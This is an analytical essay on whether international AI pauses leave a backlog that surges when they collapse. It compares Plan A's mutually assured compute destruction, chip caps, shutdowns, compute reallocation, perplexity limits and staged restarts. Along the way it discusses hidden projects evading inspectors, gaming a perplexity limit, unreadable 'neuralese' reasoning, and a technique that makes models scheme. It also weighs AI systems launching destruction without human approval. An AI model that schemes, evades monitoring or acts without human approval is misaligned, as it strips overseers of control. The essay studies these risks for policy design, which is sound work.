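No published evidence shows a surge after OpenAI's pauses. The company released new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). That was less than seven weeks after training resumed, but a release date does not show how fast capabilities were rising. Anthropic's delay had not ended by early December, so there is no restart to examine yet.

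AI development sped up in 2026, but nobody attributes this to a pause. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) dates a drastic acceleration across the field to roughly that summer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, credits his company's faster progress mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

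This acceleration would make a small surge hard to detect. OpenAI counted more experiments per active researcher in August, when the first pause ended, than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. But the number had been rising all year, along with the company's compute and its use of coding agents, so August would probably have set a record even without a pause.

Any surge would also have been small. If research capacity doubles every year, as Gan assumes, it grows by about 2 percent during an 11-day halt, 3 percent during a two-week halt and 8 percent during a six-week halt. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to notice a change of 2 or 3 percent. The halts under discussion are far longer, and capacity would grow 32-fold during a five-year halt. Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,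 Part 2*, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

The 2026 pauses differ from a long international halt in other ways too. Rivals kept working, so OpenAI could learn from their new methods and products when it restarted. Investors had no reason to cancel data centres, and researchers had no time to leave or get out of practice. Each company chose when to restart, so none of the pauses collapsed.

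These halts are more useful as evidence about how a laboratory stops and restarts work. OpenAI moved most of the affected compute to other models within about a week, which supports the assumption that developers can redirect installed chips quickly. It restarted the paused work more slowly, because each piece had to pass new security checks first. A laboratory that restarted because a rival had broken a treaty might skip those checks, and could then return its chips to frontier training as quickly as OpenAI moved its own away.

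## Can a pause be designed so that its collapse does less harm?

The harm from a collapse depends on what developers have ready when it happens, and the governments that design a pause can influence that. They can let chips accumulate and prepare to destroy them, cap the number of chips while methods improve, stop both chip growth and improvement in methods, or slow research without stopping it.

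### Let compute grow, but keep it destructible

Plan A, set out in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, lets the world keep building chips and relies on governments being able to destroy them. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* gives the timetable. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop developing new models, while existing ones remain available to customers. By 2030 most other countries have joined a consortium that supervises AI development. Capabilities then rise in steps to the level of top human experts by 2035, when AI does about 85 percent of all work. They stay there until 2039 while researchers work on alignment. From 2040 the consortium relaxes the limits if researchers can show the systems are safe.

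Plan A keeps moving because any agreement is unlikely to last, according to *Introducing Plan A*, which cites the record of arms control. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Hidden chips also limit how long an agreement could work. The project calculates that a secret programme using the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors might miss would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. As technology improves, a university cluster may eventually be enough to train a dangerous system, and inspectors could not find every cluster of that size.

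Capabilities can rise through more compute or better methods, and Plan A favours compute. Inspectors can count chips and governments can destroy them, but nobody can withdraw a method once it is published. More compute also lets developers run large models that reason in readable text, whereas more efficient methods may lead to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal codes people cannot read. Davidson, who criticises the plan, agrees this is a big advantage.

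Another reason is that a hidden project can use any method that leaks, but not the chips in other people's data centres. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project assumes a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, in a world that has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research. At Gan's elasticity of one half, the hidden project would advance at about a fourteenth of the pace possible with all the world's research chips combined.

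The plan guards against a collapse with mutually assured compute destruction. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can easily destroy them, and American chips stop working unless China keeps sending them encrypted permission. China puts its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If one country catches the other breaking the deal, it withholds permission and destroys the other's data centres. Chip factories and robots are in special zones that the rival can also destroy, because a country that kept them could soon rebuild. Each country also stores about as much compute as it had before the deal, and this reserve is not under threat of destruction.

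Some objections are about where the data centres would go. One reader put the capacity of Mongolia's entire power grid at about 2 gigawatts, roughly what OpenAI's data centres had at the end of 2025. The project replied that so much new compute would need new power stations wherever it went. Mowshowitz quotes another critic, who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres when the reason for putting them there is that Canada is an easy target for the United States. Mowshowitz doesn't think persuading the voters would be especially hard if Canada earned enough from the data centres.

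Destroying compute would prevent a catch-up surge only if almost all of it were destroyed. Suppose compute grows 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, and an attack then destroys 90 percent of it, leaving 1,000 times the 2030 stock. At an elasticity of one half, research could still go about 32 times as fast as in 2030, compared with 100 times as fast without the attack. Even if the attack destroyed 99 percent, research could go ten times as fast. Banned methods would survive any attack, because Plan A requires researchers to publish them.

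### Would governments destroy the chips in time?

One of Davidson's three doubts about this threat is that inspectors might take several days to notice a breach. By then an intelligence explosion might be over, or far enough along for the cheat to save its best models and ideas before losing its data centres. The cheat would then begin the race to rebuild with a decisive lead. Expert-level AI systems could also help a cheat look for weaknesses in the monitoring, so Davidson proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse such work.

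A delay of days is fatal only if an explosion can happen within days. Davidson's figure of 600 times the ordinary speed implies that this is possible in 2040. In 2033, at an elasticity of one half, an explosion that would ordinarily take a year would still take about five weeks. Inspectors who needed three days would probably be in time in 2033 but might be too late in 2040.

The AI Futures Project's plan relies on thorough monitoring. One reader quotes its target as 99.99 percent confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9 percent of compute. The project also expects lie detectors and better verification technology to make hidden projects very unlikely by 2040. The target measures how much compute inspectors have checked, but not how quickly they would notice a breach. It also becomes less reassuring as total compute grows. If compute has grown 10,000-fold since 2030, the unverified 0.1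 percent is ten times all the compute that existed that year.

Davidson also doubts that a government could act quickly enough after noticing a breach. The other side may have prepared to defend its data centres, or disabled the permission system in its chips. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centres. If a third power such as Europe caught up, some of its data centres would probably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither country could destroy all of them alone, so each would have to trust its main rival to destroy the rest.

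Most of all, Davidson doubts that a government would choose to carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. By the same logic, China would leave American data centres alone because the United States would destroy China's in return. But Plan A depends on China being willing to attack them if the United States breaks the deal. At that point, China could either race or destroy the American data centres and lose its own, along with the factories and robots that by then would make up most of the physical economy.

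Destroying compute would also leave China worse placed in a race. Under Plan A, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 percent, but the American advantage is ten to one in the reserves that would survive an attack. A government would therefore carry out the threat only if it still believed that losing control of AI was worse than losing most of its economy. New leaders may not believe this, and Davidson notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to remove export controls on its chips, with far less at stake.

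Readers of the scenario disagree about whether fear of AI would stop both governments from cheating on the treaty. One expects that neither would try, because a government willing to sign such a deal must be afraid of AI. Another replies that each side would still gain power from an AI slightly stronger than the treaty allows, so more fear would lead governments to agree on a lower limit but would not remove the temptation to exceed it.

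Davidson suggests that AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval if they detected a breach. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also make false alarms far more dangerous. If the systems had a 1 percent chance each year of mistaking something harmless for a breach, the chance of a mistaken attack within ten years would be almost 10 percent.

According to Mowshowitz, Plan A relies partly on mutually assured compute destruction to address the danger of accumulated compute. If nobody carried out the threat to destroy compute, a collapse would release all the chips and all the banned methods. It would also leave more competitors, because Plan A lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier and brings China close to the United States. Davidson is still sympathetic to the plan because he thinks it reduces the risk of AI takeover more than it increases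 the risk of Chinese dominance.

### Cap the chips and let methods improve

Davidson proposes the reverse of Plan A. Governments would ban new chips and chip factories, and capabilities would rise slowly through better methods. If this agreement collapsed, developers would have no more compute than when it began. Under Gan's equation, a laboratory that went back to its old share of capability research would advance at its ordinary pace from any level of capability, however long the pause had lasted. More chips would take at least one or two quarters to come into use, and new data centres up to two years, so governments would have some time to restore the agreement. But the laboratory would already have a more capable system than when the pause began.

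Davidson is not sure that capping chips is safer than Plan A but argues for starting with it because it is easier to change course. If new methods produced systems that nobody could be sure were aligned, governments could allow more chips instead, although building them would take time. But if Plan A's monitoring proved too slow, governments would have to destroy valuable data centres and factories, which they would be very reluctant to do. Nobody yet knows how quickly inspectors can detect a breach or whether they can rule out hidden projects, and a government that starts by capping chips can wait to find out.

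The weakness of this argument is that discoveries are hard to reverse too. Suppose that after five years of slow progress, researchers learned how to train a dangerous system on a small cluster. Governments could then allow more chips, but they could not make people forget the method.

Methods can also leak to hidden projects. Davidson suggests improving security and favoring methods that work only at large scale. Developers could also design their software and chips for each other, so that stolen software would run badly on other chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that most measurable progress came from methods that help far more at large scale. This is encouraging, because a small hidden project would gain little from such methods, but it also suggests that capabilities might hardly improve under a strict chip cap.

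Systems may also become harder to understand, because developers without extra compute would have more reason to use neuralese, which needs less of it. Davidson replies that people will have to learn to align such systems eventually, and that under this plan they would have help from weaker AI that still reasons in readable text. The two plans differ in how capable that weaker AI would be.

A commenter on Davidson's essay thinks progress through software would be much less predictable, because somebody might find a new kind of AI that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning after training. The commenter also doubts that the American and Chinese governments could agree on which research to allow.

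One critic of *AI 2040* illustrates that problem with an imaginary case. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data, and its model begins to seem smarter, though standard tests do not show it. The American agency responsible has only 200 staff, and it also receives complaints that a European model is biased against minorities and that a computing cluster in the ocean is harming fish. By the time it has talked to the Indian regulator, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. Months later, tests suggest the technique makes models more likely to scheme against people, and the president has to persuade other leaders to give up the technique.

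The critic doubts that governments could slow progress in methods by more than half. If better methods ordinarily reduce the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, progress at half that rate would still reduce it about sixteenfold over five years. Plan A would face the same problem, since it also has to slow methods. According to another reader, Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, has conceded that most of the slowing has to come from regulation and that publishing research will not be enough. The problem matters more under Davidson's alternative, where nearly all progress comes from methods.

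A more optimistic reader thinks that restricting the supply of compute would itself substantially slow progress in methods, and could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. But such a cap might be harder to negotiate. *Introducing Plan A* argues that China would sign partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Freezing the number of chips would keep China behind, unless the treaty also shared out the existing ones.

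### Stop both chips and methods

MIRI's draft international agreement of November 2025 restricts both chips and research. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, and further training of existing models above 10^23 operations. Owners of clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them at registered, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need about five years to reach the 10^24 cap, so smaller clusters would pose little threat with existing methods.

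The draft also bans research (on algorithms and some hardware) that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Companies could still run existing systems that the parties consider safe.

The argument for such broad limits is that a pause fails if it leaves a backlog, because the danger it delayed then arrives faster. *AI 2040* describes a complete shutdown, called Plan S, as an alternative. One reader objected that Plan S would let chip factories expand, and that a much faster takeoff after a breakdown could make the whole shutdown harmful. MIRI's draft has a milder form of the same problem. Its inspectors track new chips from the factory to registered sites, but factories can still make them for existing AI services.

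*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes removing this backlog too, by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. A reader of *AI 2040* describes a possible treaty under which governments would destroy many existing chips, the factories and their most advanced machines, and disperse the engineering teams. The reader estimates that rebuilding the industry and training frontier systems again would take 10 to 20 years. Under Gan's equation, laboratories would restart at half their old pace if compute had fallen to a quarter of its old level.

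China's attempt to build its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, gives some idea of how long rebuilding might take. Another reader dates the effort to about 2019, and cites a Reuters report that engineers completed a prototype in 2025 and aim to make working chips by 2028. The effort would then have taken almost a decade, even though the team included former employees of ASML, the Dutch company that makes such machines. But other countries were restricting China's access to parts and expertise. After a treaty collapsed, the major powers could work with their allies and might rebuild faster, especially if the old designs survived.

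A hidden project would be more valuable in a world with few chips. In its reply, the AI Futures Project says dismantling the chip supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but imagines a secret project with 100,000 chips. Those chips would give a country little strategic advantage under Plan A. But if the world had stopped making advanced chips, the secret project might improve its methods ten- or a hundredfold by 2040 and come within a few years of automating AI research.

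The reader thinks that espionage would probably expose a hidden AI project, and that the project's chips might wear out after about five years with no replacements. Even if the project built a superior AI, that AI would have no huge data centres or robot armies to take over. This is a good point, because the same hidden AI would be far more dangerous under Plan A.

Stopping both inputs also means doing without the AI helpers that Plan A would use for safety research. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that this is a great loss. In a quote shared by Mowshowitz, he says people working with AI on alignment would probably reach wrong answers and press ahead anyway. Soares would support trying Plan A mainly because it might convince leaders to switch to a shutdown. Plan A argues that governments are unlikely to agree to a shutdown, and that such an agreement would be unstable if they did.

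### Slow research instead of stopping it

Companies could also reduce the share of compute that goes to capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a way to verify this. Each company would record every job on its chips, classify it by whether it makes AI more capable, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Safety research that also improves capabilities would count as capability research.

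In their example, a company starts with 64 percent of its compute in capability research and 19 percent in serving customers. After the change, capability research falls to 19 percent, serving customers rises to 51 percent, and safety and other non-capability research rises from 4 to 11 percent. The company also spends more on systems that check for misuse.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They say this delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to set up a longer-lasting policy. They call their estimate rough and are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

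Gan's equation gives a similar result. Reducing research's share of compute from 64 to 15 percent cuts the pace by about half. If a laboratory kept to this cap throughout a takeoff that would otherwise last 18 months, the takeoff would last about 27 months. But the cap allows more research compute as total compute grows. When compute has quadrupled after a year, 15 percent of it is almost as much as 64 percent was at the start.

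The cap therefore leaves a backlog, even though research never stops. If the cap collapsed after a year, the laboratory could double its pace by returning to its old share. On the same assumptions, it would finish takeoff about nine months after the collapse, compared with about 11 months after the end of a full one-year halt. A slowdown would leave less of takeoff to complete than a halt of the same length, but the laboratory would restart at the same research capacity in both cases.

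How quickly the laboratory could do this depends mostly on what the compute was being used for. OpenAI took compute from Astra and moved most of it to other models within about a week, but that compute stayed within its own research. Compute that serves customers would take longer to recover, because the company has contracts and needs the revenue. Some of it may be at small sites poorly suited to large training runs. But a laboratory does not need every chip back at once, and a government in a race could let it break the contracts. The first large transfer might take days or weeks. Audited disclosures would reveal the change, but perhaps not until the next report.

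In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress propose setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous. The government would wait until AI crossed a threshold before encouraging companies to move compute and other resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI, so no backlog would build up before then. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks.

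Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested limiting the models themselves by their perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

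In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a limit on pre-training perplexity would help, but less than other ways of slowing down. A company could cheat by making a capable model predict badly in some harmless respect. If the model gave the letter Z zero probability, for instance, its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would easily notice that, but subtler tricks might be hard to distinguish from ordinary design choices. The limit also doesn't cover progress in later stages of training, which may be enough to turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers.

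Larsen and colleagues also warn that the limit would create an algorithm overhang. Companies would have good reason to keep looking for better methods without using them to train a stronger model. If the limit collapsed, a company could put all these methods into its next training run and return close to the old trend. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better pretraining methods. They acknowledge that almost any slowdown, including the one they propose, creates some backlog, and argue that a slowdown does net harm only if the later surge outweighs the time gained.

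Rules that favour safer methods have a similar effect. An earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project suggested risk limits that would encourage companies to use safer algorithms even if they were ten times less efficient. A laboratory that abandoned the safer algorithms after a collapse could get up to ten times as much out of the same compute.

How soon developers can use a backlog may matter as much as its size. If a rule only postpones releases, a company can release a finished model the day the pause ends. Under a perplexity limit, the company would have to train a new model once the pause ended, which could take months.

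| Design | What a collapse releases | Rough time before developers can use it | Main cost | What could defeat the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing but destructible compute | Banned methods, and any chips that nobody destroys | Days to weeks | Data centres and factories open to attack by a rival | Slow detection, or a government that will not carry out the threat |
| Chip cap with slow progress in methods | Designs, money and a more capable starting system | Months to years for more chips | Less compute for customers and safety research | Leaks, or a method that needs few chips |
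| Limits on chips and methods | Little, if chip production also stops | Up to 10 to 20 years if governments dismantle the industry | Fewer benefits from AI, and limits on research | Hidden projects, or loss of political support |
| Compute reallocation | Compute that was serving customers or doing safety work | Days to weeks | Slower progress in capabilities | Growing compute, or misclassified research |
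| Perplexity limit | Methods and compute that developers have not used for pretraining | Months | Weaker new base models | Gaming, or progress in later training |

### Restart in stages

A surge is easier to prevent when the pause ends as planned. In Plan A, the United States and China raise a shared limit on capabilities together. *Introducing Plan A* suggests that even after 2040, aligned AI systems should be free to take until 2100 if they need that long to make superintelligence safe.

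A limit on the share of compute used for capability research would have to start very low after a long pause. Under Gan's equation, a laboratory restarting after five years would need to use only about 0.05 percent of its compute on this research to follow an ordinary 18-month takeoff. If regulators started the limit there and let it double every three months, takeoff would last just under a year, compared with one month after a sudden return to 50 percent. Capability research would still be using only about 0.4 percent of compute at the end. Even a limit that started at 5 percent would allow takeoff to finish in about three months.

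Regulators would also have to tie each increase to test results, since a fixed timetable would continue even if the last increase had revealed a serious fault. OpenAI did something similar in 2026, when it restarted each piece of work only after that work met new security rules. Countries would need to agree beforehand on who judges the tests, because a country that was behind would have a reason to call every result unsafe or every result safe.

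A staged restart would do little to slow a government that had already broken the agreement, since that government would be racing for an advantage and would not keep to a research share of 0.05 percent. Rivals that kept to the schedule would risk falling behind. If its response window was long enough, a country might still hold its own companies to the stages for a few weeks while inspectors found out whether the breach was serious.

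The stages could be more useful if the parties agreed beforehand how to respond to a small breach. If one country slightly exceeded the limit, the others could move up one stage together instead of abandoning every restriction. This might keep inspectors in the data centres and prevent a minor violation from setting off a race. But it would weaken deterrence, because a country that expected its rivals to move up only one stage would have less to lose by cheating.
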